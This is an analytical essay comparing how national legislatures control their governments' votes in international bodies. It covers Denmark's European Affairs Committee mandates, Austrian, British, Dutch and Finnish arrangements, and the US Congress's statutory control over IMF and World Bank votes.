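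The drawback is that parties can let a mandate through without taking a position. The committee's published minutes name only the parties that objected. For example, Folketingets Europaudvalg's *Beslutningsreferat fra møde i Europaudvalget fredag den 27. juni 2025* (2025) records that the Denmark Democrats, the Red–Green Alliance and the Danish People's Party opposed the mandate on the EU's 2026 budget. The minutes do not show which of the other parties supported it and which merely tolerated it. This kind of silence helps Danish minority governments get their mandates, but the German Constitutional Court would not accept it as consent to a treaty change.

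### Does the mandate bind the minister?

The mandate does not legally bind ministers. The act on Denmark's accession to the Community still requires the government only to inform the committee. The duty to seek a mandate comes from the committee's reports, which are political agreements with the government. The method of counting seats rests on the practice of successive chairs. The secretariat records the mandate in the committee's minutes, which a foreign minister has told the committee cannot bind the government in constitutional law. Foreign ministers have an interest in that conclusion, but the legal texts support it.

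The Folketing could change this. EU Reform Group's *The Danish Parliament in Europe* points out that the Danish Supreme Court, in its 1998 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, held that parliament could decide whether to put the government's participation in the EU under further democratic control. Parliament has preferred to keep the statute short. According to Schymik, the drafters in 1972 wanted to be able to adapt the committee's work as European cooperation developed.

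A mandate protects the minister politically because, according to the committee's guide, a government that stays within its mandate can be reasonably sure that the Folketing will not bring it down over its position in the Council. A minister who departs from the mandate loses that assurance. The committee has also issued reports that reconstruct and criticise a minister's handling of a particular case. The Folketing can also pass a vote of no confidence, which forces the minister to resign. Ninety votes are always enough for that, so any group of parties large enough to refuse a mandate can also remove a minister who ignores one.

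How serious this threat is depends on who holds those 90 seats. Under a minority government, parties outside the cabinet hold them, and some may want an excuse to remove the minister. Under a majority government, some members of the governing parties would have to vote for removal. Even a hostile majority may hesitate to remove a minister over one directive, since the Council will already have counted the Danish vote and Denmark will have to apply the result anyway.

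The mandate's content matters just as much. A minister who has attached "great weight" to a demand can give it up in the final hours of a negotiation and still be within the mandate. Only a demand of "decisive weight" determines how the minister must vote, and a minister who then votes no can still be outvoted under qualified majority voting. The committee cannot raise the weight given to a demand or write its own mandate. It can reject the minister's proposal, and the minister must then return with a different one. Its power is therefore mainly the power to refuse, although a party whose seats the minister needs can demand something in return for not objecting.

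### A record without refusals

The secretariat publishes a yearly count of objections. For the parliamentary year 2023–24, Folketingets Europaudvalg's *Opgørelse over tilslutning til forhandlingsoplæg i Europaudvalget i folketingsåret 2023-2024* (2024) lists 81 mandates, of which five (6.2%) drew no objection from any party or independent member on the committee. For the following year, Folketingets Europaudvalg's *Opgørelse over tilslutning til forhandlingsoplæg i Europaudvalget i folketingsåret 2024-2025* (2025) lists 71, of which six (8.5%) drew no objection. The table converts the secretariat's figures into the number of mandates each party opposed.

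| Party | Opposed in 2023–24 (of 81) | Opposed in 2024–25 (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats, Venstre and Moderates (the government) | 0 | 0 |
| Conservatives | 3 | 3 |
| Social Liberals | 2 | 12 |
| Liberal Alliance | 13 | 9 |
| The Alternative | 10 | 11 |
| Socialist People's Party | 10 | 13 |
| Denmark Democrats | 22 | 21 |
| Red–Green Alliance | 41 | 37 |
| Danish People's Party | 51 | 32 |

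Open disagreement is therefore routine. The Red–Green Alliance on the left and the Danish People's Party on the right opposed a large share of the mandates in both years, and even the Social Liberals, one of the most pro-European parties, objected to twelve in 2024–25. But these two years are weak evidence of the committee's power to refuse a mandate, because Denmark then had a narrow majority government, which is rare there. The opposition had almost no chance of assembling 90 seats while the three governing parties voted together. The current minority government will be a better test.

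Refusals are also hard to find in older evidence, which covers minority governments. In 2008, Schymik could not find any account in the academic literature of the committee turning down a mandate. This may be because the committee approves whatever it gets, or because ministers only present positions they expect it to accept.

Ministers probably adjust their positions before meeting the committee. Rickers Olesen says that they often ask the parties beforehand whether a majority opposes them, and they can also give way during the meeting. Mogens Lykketoft, a former foreign minister, said in 2001 that only a fool did not fear the committee. This evidence shows that ministers take the meeting seriously, but not that it changes what they do in Brussels. Schymik left that question to further research. One could compare the government's first written view of a proposal with the mandate it later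 presents, but lobbying or news from the Council, rather than parliament, might explain any difference.

The way parties use mandates offers better evidence. Finke and Melzer (2012), in *Parliamentary Scrutiny of EU Law Proposals in Denmark*, studied why some proposals between 2006 and 2008 led to a mandate while others left the government free to choose its position. They found three explanations:

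- A party outside the government, whose support the minority cabinet needed, tended to ask for a mandate when it feared that ministers would collude with foreign governments against its interests.
- A coalition partner asked for one to control the responsible minister when the governing parties disagreed among themselves.
- The minister asked for one when most Danish parties stood together against a hostile majority in the Council.

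Parties would have little reason to demand mandates that made no difference. The first explanation also fits Moravcsik's theory closely, because in it a party tries to stop a government from using foreign partners to escape control at home. The last explanation fits less well, because in it the minister seeks parliamentary control, perhaps because it helps in bargaining.

Finke and Melzer's results also suggest that the number of refusals is a poor measure of how well the system binds ministers. When the cabinet lacks a majority, a supporting party can use the mandate to hold the minister to an earlier bargain, and if the minister keeps to it, the committee has nothing to refuse.

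### Too late, and too few people

Danish parliamentarians and officials complain most often about the timing of the mandate. Rickers Olesen says the government usually seeks it just before the national ambassadors in Brussels adopt their position. By then the negotiations are almost over and little can change. Working groups of officials have often decided the details before the ambassadors even see them.

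Sometimes the government has sought a mandate even later. At one meeting in February 2008, it asked the committee for mandates on eight matters that the ambassadors had already agreed and that ministers would approve without debate. The committee protested. The government expressed regret and blamed the haste of Slovenia, which then chaired the Council.

The way the EU legislates had made the problem worse. Since 1999 the Council and the European Parliament have been able to agree a law at first reading, after informal talks between a few negotiators from each side. *Out of Time* (Jensen and Martinsen, 2014) reports that they concluded 80% of their joint legislation this way in 2008–09. Once the negotiators have reached a compromise, nobody wants to reopen it. Jensen and Martinsen surveyed 37 national parliamentary chambers in early 2010, and 16 said their governments did not inform them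 about such deals at all. Only seven said they were involved and could give binding instructions.

According to the Danish Parliament's *The European Affairs Committee*, a 2006 report moved the mandate earlier, from when a matter reached the Council's agenda to before the government settled the Danish position. Fifteen years later, the EU Reform Group still concluded from its interviews in Copenhagen and Brussels that parliament's involvement "is too weak and comes too late".

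Another complaint is that few members of parliament take part. The committee has 29 members, including substitutes, but in practice one person from each party attends and handles every subject, from fisheries to banking. Party leaders and the specialist committees, whose members know the subjects, have mostly had little involvement in EU matters. Because a party's position counts for all its seats, one spokesperson can speak for the whole party and may commit colleagues who have never heard of the proposal.

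The prime minister never asks for a mandate before national leaders meet in the European Council. The usual justification is that the European Council does not pass laws, although it can give up national vetoes under the general bridging clause and often settles political disputes that ministers cannot. The responsible minister can obtain a mandate from the committee before a summit, but the government decides whether one is necessary. The government also consults a separate foreign policy committee.

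### What the reformers asked for and what they got

The committee set up the EU Reform Group in 2020, ahead of the fiftieth anniversary of Danish membership. The group included a former EU commissioner, a former ambassador to the EU and a professor of constitutional law. It made 22 recommendations in October 2021. The Folketing's Standing Orders Committee replied in July 2022 with *EU-reformgruppens anbefalinger*. The European Affairs Committee then had to negotiate the details with the government, which led to *Folketingets prioritering af EU-sager og tidlig inddragelse af fagudvalg og Europaudvalget* (2023). The table tracks the three main proposals.

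| | Reform group, 2021 | Standing Orders Committee, 2022 | Agreement with the government, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government seeks a mandate | As a rule, at least three months before the Council agrees its position | As a rule, at least eight weeks before, with reasons if that proves impossible | The government must "strive" for eight weeks and explain orally if it cannot manage it |
| Specialist committees | Approve a general mandate early on important proposals | Discuss priority proposals early; the minister says how the government will take members' views into account | Discuss 10 to 15 priority proposals a year with the minister in closed meetings |
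| Advance notice | The wording of the mandate | The expected weights, in the written note | The expected weights, eight days ahead, normally in an unpublished note |

Some of the group's ideas stalled in 2022. The group wanted party leaders to debate the year's EU priorities in the chamber, but the Standing Orders Committee thought it would be too hard to get them all together. The group also wanted specialist committees to appoint rapporteurs, members who would follow a proposal and press the committee's view in Copenhagen and Brussels. The Standing Orders Committee instead accepted "coordinators", who could organise hearings and gather information but would not speak for their committee.

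The proposals grew weaker at each stage. Some weakening is to be expected when a parliament needs the government's agreement to tighten control over it, but the Standing Orders Committee had already cut the proposed three months to eight weeks before negotiations with the government began. The 2023 agreement also lets the government ask for a mandate at shorter notice for almost any reason, since it allows this because of the state of the EU negotiations "or for other reasons".

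Setting a mandate early is difficult because, according to the agreement, when a specialist committee first discusses a proposal, many important questions are still open and nobody knows what Denmark can realistically achieve. A mandate given at that stage would be either too vague to constrain the minister or so specific that the minister would soon need another. A late mandate can be precise, but by then other governments may have stopped listening. Under the agreement, members therefore give their views early and a mandate later. After the first discussion, the secretariat summarises what each party said and the committee's chair sends the summary to the minister, who should respond to it, as far as possible, when seeking the mandate.

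The new advance notice may be more useful than the eight-week target, because the government can give it however fast the Council moves. Before, spokespeople often learned the government's exact demands only when the minister read them out, and had to respond at the same meeting. They now have eight days to consult colleagues who know the subject. The committee and the government agreed to evaluate the new arrangements by the end of the 2025–26 parliamentary year.

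## How do other European parliaments bind their ministers?

Danish ministers have only a political duty to keep to their mandates. Austria, which joined the EU in 1995, made parliament's instructions legally binding under its constitution. Britain and the Netherlands, like Germany, required parliament's consent before ministers could agree to certain decisions. Finland's parliament instead tries to influence its ministers before negotiators in Brussels have settled much.

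### Austria: an opinion that binds the vote

Article 23e of the Austrian constitution (given in English in the Austrian Parliament's *EU Pocket Guide*, 2019) lets the National Council, the directly elected chamber, adopt an "opinion" on any EU proposal. The opinion binds the minister in both the negotiations and the final vote if the proposal would become a binding EU act and would affect federal legislation in the same field. Austrian ministers do not have to seek a mandate, so they can choose their own position until parliament acts.

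A parliament can bind its ministers without involving the full chamber. In Austria, a 26-member Main Committee has passed most of this work to a subcommittee of 16 but kept treaty changes and EU summits for itself (Karl 2015, *Das österreichische Parlament als Akteur der Europäischen Integration*). The Federal Council, which represents the provinces, can also bind a minister, but only on EU acts that would require a constitutional change reducing the provinces' powers.

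An Austrian minister may depart from a binding opinion only for "compelling integration and foreign policy reasons", and must first bring the matter back to the National Council. Its members can block the departure only if the EU act would require a change to Austria's constitution, and they must object within a reasonable time. The minister must report back after the vote and give reasons for any departure.

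EU law helps explain why Austria allows exceptions. Ennoeckl notes in a legal opinion that the EU treaties do not regulate whether a country may bind its representative in the Council. Lawyers accept in principle that it may, as long as the Council can still function and the country respects its duty of loyalty to the EU. An instruction that allowed no exceptions would be harder to reconcile with those limits.

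A dispute over online surveillance shows how a minister can avoid the exception. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse, called "chat control" by critics, that would have let authorities order online services to scan private messages. That November the subcommittee instructed ministers to approve the law only if it respected fundamental rights (the Austrian Parliament's *Opinion pursuant to Art. 23e Federal Constitutional Law* (2022)). The opinion's explanatory text ruled out any general duty on platforms to monitor users' content and required the law to leave end-to-end encryption intact. Conservatives, Greens, social democrats and liberals supported the instruction, according to epicenter.works' *Binding Resolution of the Austrian Parliament against the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation*.

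Austria was still helping to block the proposal when Hungary chaired the Council, according to heise online's *Surveillance dossier in the EU Council*. But on 26 November 2025 it supported a compromise. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) reports that the compromise requires platforms to assess the risk of abuse and lets national authorities order them to remove or block illegal content. In *Österreich sagt ja zur Chatkontrolle*, opposition member Zorba (2025) complained that the government had abandoned a three-year-old position without any evident public justification, and asked whether it had gone back to parliament first.

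The interior minister, Karner (2026), said in his reply *Österreich sagt ja zur Chatkontrolle* that the government had not returned to parliament because it had not departed from the opinion. The compromise dropped the scanning orders and protected encryption, and the ministries concerned had checked that it met parliament's conditions. This reading is plausible, since the opinion was aimed mainly at the scanning orders. But it leaves the minister to judge whether he is departing from an opinion and so must return to parliament. The subcommittee could have adopted a stricter opinion before the vote, but only if its members had noticed the change in time. The ambassadors in Brussels had discussed dropping the scanning orders only three weeks before the vote.

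A parallel clause lets Austria's provinces bind federal ministers on subjects where the provinces make the law. In June 2024 the environment minister, Leonore Gewessler, voted for the EU's nature restoration law despite a legally binding opinion from the provinces. The Chancellor had written that Gewessler had no mandate to vote yes, but an Austrian Chancellor cannot give ministers orders. Quaritsch and Nigl (2024) describe the argument that followed over whether she had violated the constitution.

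A binding opinion also applied to Austria's vote on the EU's trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, but parliament uses the power sparingly. Karl counts six opinions under Article 23e in 2013, from 26 meetings across the two chambers. The committees also adopt non-binding recommendations, called "findings", in place of opinions. Members of the governing parties may prefer findings because these let them state a view without binding their own minister.

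### Britain: approval by Act of Parliament

Britain's European Union Act 2011 barred ministers from supporting listed EU decisions until Parliament had approved them. Some decisions needed an Act of Parliament, and the most far-reaching, such as adopting the euro, also needed a referendum, though none was ever held under the Act. The Act also barred ministers from letting a listed decision pass by unanimity or consensus without that approval, so they could not avoid the rule by abstaining.

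Section 8 covered the EU's flexibility clause. As in Germany, each use normally needed approval by statute, but one Act could cover several uses. The British version did not require an Act if both Houses agreed by simple motion that a measure was urgent, or for some low-risk measures, such as those renewing or repealing existing rules.

Under this procedure, the UK Parliament's *European Union (Approvals) Act 2013* (2013) approved two flexibility-clause decisions, one on publishing the EU's Official Journal electronically and the other setting the 2013–2017 work programme of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. It also approved a decision on the number of European Commissioners, under a different section of the 2011 Act. According to Parallel Parliament's *European Union (Approvals) Act 2013*, the bill was introduced on 26 November 2012 and passed 94 days later, on 28 February 2013. The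 agency's new programme period had already begun by then.

Three months is a long time for decisions of this kind, although the government introduced the bill and could expect its majority to pass it. Members could veto the decisions but had little chance to influence their content. The Act identifies each draft by its Council document number, so Parliament was approving a finished text that it could not rewrite and that every other government also had to accept.

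In January 2014, the UK Parliament passed another Act approving decisions under the flexibility clause, the *European Union (Approvals) Act 2014*. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 repealed the 2011 Act as Britain prepared to leave the EU.

### The Netherlands: silence as consent

The Dutch parliament created its right of consent in the statute that approved the Maastricht Treaty in 1992. The government had to submit any draft justice or home affairs decision that would bind the country to both chambers and obtain their consent before the Dutch representative could agree to it. The European Parliament had little say in this field at the time, so national parliaments were the main democratic check.

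Members did not have to vote on every draft, because their silence counted as consent unless either chamber asked for an explicit decision within 15 days. The time limit kept the workload manageable, but the German Constitutional Court refused to accept this kind of rule for treaty changes in 2009. The government could also submit a draft confidentially when compelling circumstances required secrecy.

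After the Lisbon Treaty made majority voting the norm in justice and home affairs, the Dutch parliament kept the right mainly for decisions that still required unanimity. One was the creation of the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. In late 2016 a majority in the Dutch lower house opposed joining. The Netherlands stayed out when 20 other countries founded the office in 2017, and joined in 2018 after a new coalition agreed to take part. The Dutch parliament could keep its own country out but could not stop the others, because the EU treaties let a smaller group go ahead.

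### Finland: early and by agreement

The Grand Committee of Finland's 200-member parliament has 25 full members. The constitution requires the government to send parliament, without delay, any EU proposal on a matter that parliament would otherwise decide. This test is a natural way to choose the committee's work because it follows the existing domestic division between laws and government decisions. A different committee handles foreign and defence policy.

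The Martens Centre study *Six Ways to Better Involve National Parliaments in EU Affairs* (Fasone, Lupo and Rozenberg, 2026) describes how Finland's system works. The Grand Committee can ask specialist committees for their opinions and usually follows them. It tries to give the government its view before member states' officials discuss the matter in Brussels, and it hears ministers again on the Friday before a Council meeting. The Finnish prime minister appears before the committee before and after every EU summit, whereas a Danish prime minister never asks for a mandate.

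The Grand Committee's position is not legally binding, and members usually word it loosely so that ministers have room to negotiate. A minister who departs from it must explain why to the committee in detail. The constitution guarantees parliament access to information, but whether ministers follow the committee's position depends on politics. Party leaders and the chairs of other committees have often sat on the Grand Committee, so a minister who ignores it risks offending people whose support the government needs.

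Fasone and colleagues cite the 2011 negotiations on the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's permanent rescue fund, as an example of the system's influence. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee influenced the Finnish position in those negotiations, and did so again in 2020 over the legal basis of the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

The Grand Committee meets behind closed doors and does not publish its debates, which makes compromise easier but prevents voters from following the discussion. Its authority also depends on agreement between parties. After the Eurosceptic Finns Party made large gains in 2011, votes and dissenting opinions became more common. Agreement largely returned once that party joined a government, but broke down again over the recovery fund. A minister can more easily disregard a committee divided along party lines, because the governing parties will probably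 defend the minister.

### The scrutiny reserve in practice

Many parliaments that do not issue mandates rely on a scrutiny reserve, which gives them time to examine a proposal but does not determine what the minister must do afterwards. The EU treaties also require the Council to wait eight weeks after national parliaments receive a draft law before adopting a formal position on it, though officials can continue negotiating during that time. Members of Austria's Federal Council have complained that eight weeks is too short to consult the provinces.

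A scrutiny reserve restrains only the government that makes it. Under qualified majority voting, the other states can adopt the proposal without waiting for that government's parliament. Reserves also usually allow exceptions. In Britain, where the reserve rested on resolutions of the two Houses, a minister could agree to a proposal before scrutiny was finished if there were special reasons, but then had to explain them.

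Published evidence is too sparse to show how often European governments override the reserve. Many parliaments would struggle to keep count, because they do not check what happened in the Council. *'Europeanisation' of National Parliaments in European Union Member States* (Auel and Neuhold, 2018) cites a 2017 survey in which only 15 parliaments or chambers said that their government reported back on the position it had taken in the Council. Without such a report, members may not find out that a minister agreed too soon. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, since an override may mean that a minister ignored parliament, or only that the Council met during a recess.

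### Does legal force matter more than early information?

Auel and Neuhold report that mandates are rarely binding in law. They name as exceptions the mandates of the Austrian National Council, the Estonian parliament, and the German Bundesrat on matters that belong to the Länder. Yet in a study of 40 chambers between 2010 and 2012, the four most active parliaments were those of Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Germany, and ministers in the first three face political rather than legal pressure. Austria, Estonia and the Netherlands came in the next group.

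The same study found that parliaments with stronger formal rights were generally more active. Its measure of strength combined several kinds of rights, so this does not show that legal force causes activity. The study measured activity by counting resolutions, debates, committee meetings and similar work, so a parliament could score highly without influencing a single vote. Portugal's parliament, for example, was among the active ones mainly because it sent many opinions to the European Commission.

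Austria, Finland and Sweden offer a closer comparison because all three joined the EU in 1995 and designed their systems at about the same time. *Parliamentary participation in EU affairs in Austria, Finland and Sweden* (Hegeland and Neuhold, 2002) found that Austria's parliament had the strongest legal powers but rarely used them and struggled to pick out the important proposals. Finland's and Sweden's parliaments had weaker powers but were better at selecting what to examine. The study covers only the first years of membership, and the countries differ in more than their rules. Still, it suggests that legal powers are not enough, because members must also know which proposals matter while there is still time to influence them.

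Fasone and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the Swedish case, judging ministers' duty to disclose their negotiating strategy more important than any formal right to a binding mandate. Swedish ministers brief the committee in private, and parties that disagree with the committee's position must register their dissent, which removes the ambiguity that Denmark's negative majority allows. The duty of openness also affects officials. One Swedish diplomat told Rozenberg that emails to Stockholm might reach members of parliament, which "makes you think twice before sending".

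The Martens Centre study is weaker evidence on cause and effect. It covers parliaments selected because they were already considered successful, does not try to explain why they performed well, and warns against copying them. Hungary, for example, was one of several countries that imitated the Finnish model when they joined the EU, but its parliament was among the least active in the 2010–2012 study. Lithuania and Estonia, which also drew on the model, were among the more active.

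For most EU legislation, early information probably matters more than a legal right to instruct ministers. A text changes many times before the vote, and a parliament that understands the negotiation can press its government even without that right. Parliaments also need information to use their legal powers well, which may be why the Bundestag employs 74 people in its EU affairs directorate in Berlin and keeps another seven in Brussels.

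Legal force matters more when parliament can define the decision in advance and the minister would prefer not to ask for approval. A government that wants to give up a veto can hear a committee's objections and do it anyway, unless the law forbids a yes vote. Britain's approval Acts show the drawback of applying such a ban to minor decisions, and the chat control dispute shows how much the wording matters. A rule against voting yes without an Act leaves a minister less room for interpretation than an instruction to protect fundamental rights.

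The table compares these four systems with those of Germany and Denmark.

| Country | Trigger | Who decides | Force | Way out | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Parliament adopts an opinion on a proposed EU act that affects federal law | Usually a National Council subcommittee | Legal | Compelling reasons, after returning to parliament | 2022 opinion on "chat control" |
| Britain (2011–2018) | A listed EU decision | Parliament, and voters in some cases | Legal | For the flexibility clause: urgency motions and exempt measures | 2013 Act, passed in 94 days |
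| Netherlands | Certain justice and home affairs decisions | Both chambers | Legal | Silence for 15 days counts as consent | Opposition to joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, 2016 |
| Finland | An EU proposal on a matter parliament would otherwise decide | Grand Committee, advised by specialist committees | Political; the right to information is constitutional | Minister explains the departure | Rescue fund negotiations, 2011 |
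| Germany | Listed changes to EU powers or voting rules | Both chambers by law, or the Bundestag by resolution, depending on the decision | Legal | No general exception | Approval in 2023 of the 2018 European election rules |
| Denmark | A proposal the government considers important enough | European Affairs Committee, by negative majority | Political | Minister seeks a revised mandate | Mandate on the EU's 2026 budget, granted over three parties' objections |

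## How does the US Congress direct American votes, and can a president ignore it?

The United States Congress cannot remove a president or cabinet member through a vote of no confidence, as the Danish parliament can with a minister who ignores its mandate. It can remove them only by impeachment, which is very unlikely over a World Bank loan. Congress therefore relies on statutes, conditions that the Senate attaches to treaties, and its control of funding.

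Most of the evidence comes from the IMF and the development banks, which governments own jointly and which lend mainly to poorer countries. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the president appoints the American governor and executive directors at the IMF and World Bank, with the Senate's consent. The Treasury secretary tells them how to vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Multilateral Development Banks* quotes former Treasury secretary Michael Blumenthal as saying that only the president could overrule him on these votes.

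### Decisions that need an Act of Congress

The United States joined the IMF and World Bank under the Bretton Woods Agreements Act of 1945, which contains a prior-approval rule much older than Germany's. Under this rule, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, no American official may agree to a change in the country's IMF quota, buy more World Bank shares, accept an amendment to either body's founding agreement, or lend either of them money unless Congress authorizes it by law. The Congressional Research Service (2014) describes this requirement as unique among the founding members.

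The same section sets weaker controls for other decisions. The government can approve a sale of IMF gold without a new law if the Treasury secretary certifies that the sale serves one of a few listed purposes, such as meeting a threat to the international financial system. If the IMF wants to borrow dollars from private lenders, the secretary only has to give both houses 60 days' notice before the United States consents.

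Congress also set a numerical limit on Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset that the IMF creates and distributes to members in proportion to their quotas. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on allocations to the United States*, American representatives cannot vote for allocations that would give the United States more than its quota within a set period unless Congress authorizes it by law. In 2021 the IMF created about $650 billion in Special Drawing Rights. The American share was 79.5 billion Special Drawing Rights, just under the quota of 83 billion, so the administration did not have to ask Congress. Some Democrats in Congress had wanted an allocation several times larger, and the limit probably explains why the administration did not support one.

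Prior approval can be much harder to get in the United States than it was in Britain, because a president may face a hostile majority in one or both houses of Congress, as Barack Obama did over the IMF reform of 2010.

That December, IMF members agreed to double the quotas and to move more than 6% of quota shares to emerging and developing economies. With 16.74% of the votes, the United States could block the package's amendment to the IMF's founding agreement, as the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015) explains. Since the American government could not accept the amendment without a law, Congress could hold up a change affecting 188 countries.

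Congress took five years to approve the IMF reform, although it would not increase total American commitments. The extra quota would come out of money already pledged to a supplementary IMF fund. The United States would also keep its veto over major decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015). Opponents argued that the IMF already had enough money and that emerging economies might push it towards policies that richer members disliked. In spring 2014 the Senate's version of an aid package for Ukraine included the reform, but Congress removed it before passing the bill.

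Congress finally passed the reform on 18 December 2015 as part of a spending bill for the whole federal government, which the House approved by 316 votes to 113 and the Senate by 65 to 33 (Bretton Woods Committee (2015)). By the time the reform took effect the following month, members with close to 98% of quotas had consented to their increases, according to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016).

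Those votes are weak evidence of what members of Congress thought of the IMF, because voting no would have meant rejecting the whole budget. Congress usually bundles such measures into larger bills, and between 1981 and 2015 it passed only one law on development-bank funding as a separate bill. At least three times it enacted such a law by reference, without printing the text in the bill under debate. Legislators who pass a law this way hardly take the visible responsibility for each decision that the German Constitutional Court wanted.

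The delay did give Congress bargaining power. In 2010 the IMF had created a "systemic exemption" that let it make very large loans to a country with doubtful debts, such as Greece, if refusing might destabilise other countries. Congress blocked the transfer of the supplementary money until the Treasury certified that it had taken "all necessary steps" to end the exemption. The IMF's board removed the exemption within about a year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *2016 IMF Policy Report* (2016). IMF staff had already supported removing it, so Congress was not the only cause. The same law required the American director to consult Congress before approving unusually large loans. It also set an end date of 2022 for the remaining American contribution to the supplementary fund. The Center for Global Development thought this left the next administration enough time to rebuild support in Congress.

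Another quota increase has been waiting since December 2023, when IMF members agreed to raise all quotas by 50%. It needs consent from members with 85% of total quotas. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, Italy and Mexico had not. The American quota is about 17.4% of the total, calculated from the IMF's figure, so the other members cannot reach 85% without the United States.

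The second Trump administration, in office since January 2025, supports this increase, but the Center for Global Development reports that the members of Congress who write the spending bills left out the authorisation it had requested. The IMF extended the deadline for consent in November 2025 and, in *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), moved it again to 15 November 2026. Supporters drafted an amendment to authorise the increase through the annual defence bill, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that he was still working to secure Congress's approval.

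The part of the 1945 rule that covers World Bank capital has worked much less well. It forbids the American governor to vote for a capital increase that would require the United States to buy more shares, unless Congress has authorised the vote. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2015 that the administration had not complied "for some time". Governors had voted for increases first and asked Congress for the money later.

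By then the vote has already taken effect. The United States can no longer block a capital increase at the World Bank on its own, so an increase can go ahead without American money. If Congress refuses to pay, other countries buy shares and the American share of the votes falls. Congress then faces the choice Moravcsik described, between accepting a finished deal and doing damage by refusing it. The IMF rule is harder to evade because the increase depends on each country's consent and payment, and the Treasury cannot pay without Congress. Congress had to approve the American part of the 2010 reform twice. The U.S. Code's *Quota increase* authorised the governor to consent, but only to the extent that separate spending laws had provided the money.

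Congress has also tried to stop international bodies from expanding their roles without congressional approval. The U.S. Code's *Specific actions requiring Congressional authorization* bars American officials from voting for any amendment that would change the "purpose or functions" of the African Development Fund, which lends on easy terms to poor African countries. The ban covers only formal amendments, so it would not have stopped the board in the grain reserve example.

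### Standing orders to American directors

For ordinary lending decisions, Congress instead writes general instructions into law, and the Treasury passes them on to the American directors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, divides these "legislative mandates" into two kinds in *Treasury Continues to Maintain Its Formal Process to Promote U.S. Policies* (2005). A policy mandate is an instruction to use America's "voice", "vote" or both to promote a policy. A directed vote is an instruction to oppose loans to particular countries or kinds of countries. Unlike a Danish mandate, both come from the legislature and remain in force for years.

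The table gives examples from GAO's list for the IMF. The last column shows what the wording leaves for the executive to decide.

| Law | What the American director must do | Kind | What the executive decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights, 1977 | Oppose loans to governments that engage in a pattern of gross violations, unless the money serves basic human needs | Directed vote | Whether there is a pattern, and what counts as a basic need |
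| Surplus goods, 1986 | Oppose help for producing export goods already in surplus, if American producers would suffer substantial injury | Directed vote | Whether the injury would be substantial |
| Military audits, 1996 | Oppose most loans to countries that lack a working system for auditing their armed forces and have not given the IMF information on audits | Directed vote | Whether the system works |
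| Equal employment, 1990 | Urge the IMF not to discriminate against staff | Policy mandate | When and how to press the point |
| Farm trade, 1998 | "Aggressively" promote the opening of agricultural markets | Policy mandate | When and how to press the point |

GAO counted 67 legislative mandates concerning the IMF in both 2003 and 2004, 71 in August 2005 and 70 in April 2006. Congress had enacted most of them in the previous decade. Many overlapped; nine were about trade and seven about debt. Some came from annual spending laws and expired when the funding did, though Congress usually renewed them.

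Even a directed vote leaves room for judgement, as the Austrian instruction on "chat control" did. Congress describes a type of case years in advance, and the executive decides whether a particular loan fits. The law on military audits explicitly leaves that decision to the Treasury secretary, since it applies only when the secretary "determines" that a country lacks the required system. A president who wants to support a loan to an ally can often argue that the conditions for a no vote are not met, without claiming a right to disobey Congress.

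In 1999 the Treasury set up a task force to track Congress's instructions. Its members met regularly to review the IMF's calendar, using a table that showed which instructions might apply to each country under discussion. They then looked for the best moment to make "a credible and convincing case", and officials drafted statements for the American director. They also looked ahead to countries that might soon need a loan, because a director who waits until the board's final discussion to speak up has little chance of changing a programme.

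GAO examined this process in reports from 2005 and 2006 but did not check individual votes. The reports therefore show that the Treasury took the instructions seriously, but not how often it obeyed them. GAO also could not establish how much the instructions changed the IMF. The Treasury had some influence on IMF policies, but the IMF usually decides by consensus, so it is hard to attribute the result to one member.

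The Treasury complained that so many instructions could undermine its influence, according to GAO's *Treasury Has Sustained Its Formal Process to Promote U.S. Policies* (2006). The complaint has some merit, because a director whose vote is fixed in advance cannot offer it to other members in return for a better programme, and colleagues may stop listening to a director who has dozens of causes to promote. But the Treasury has an interest in receiving fewer instructions, and a fixed vote can also help if other governments change a proposal to win American support.

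When instructed to "oppose" a development bank loan, the United States generally abstains and votes no only for emphasis. The bank can approve the loan either way, because the United States is usually outvoted when it stands alone. Germany's Integration Responsibility Act avoids the ambiguity of "oppose".

Congress also orders the Treasury to report on what it has done. The Treasury had to submit an annual report on the international financial institutions, but Congress kept requiring more detail, and around 1992 the administration decided the report was too much work and stopped producing it. The reports resumed after Congress shortened the requirement in 1998. The Congressional Research Service observes that when an administration ignores a reporting requirement, Congress can often do little except cut the development banks' funding. Publishing the votes has probably helped more. The Treasury's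 website lists American votes on development-bank loans since January 2004, with reasons whenever it opposed a loan, so outside groups can check the votes against the law.

### Conditions the Senate attaches to treaties

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty before the president can ratify it. The Senate can attach conditions to its approval, and has used them to control how the government votes on later amendments.

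In 1957, the Senate attached a condition to its approval of the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. An amendment to the statute takes effect for every member once two-thirds have accepted it, so the United States could be bound by a change it had never approved. The condition requires the president to submit every amendment to the Senate. If the Senate formally refuses its consent and the amendment is adopted anyway, the United States must leave the agency.

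This combines prior approval with exit. It protects the Senate from being overruled by other countries, but only if the Senate votes. If senators never vote on an amendment, they have not formally refused it, and it can take effect with the United States still a member. Exit is also an extreme penalty, because senators who dislike a small change might not want to leave the agency over it.

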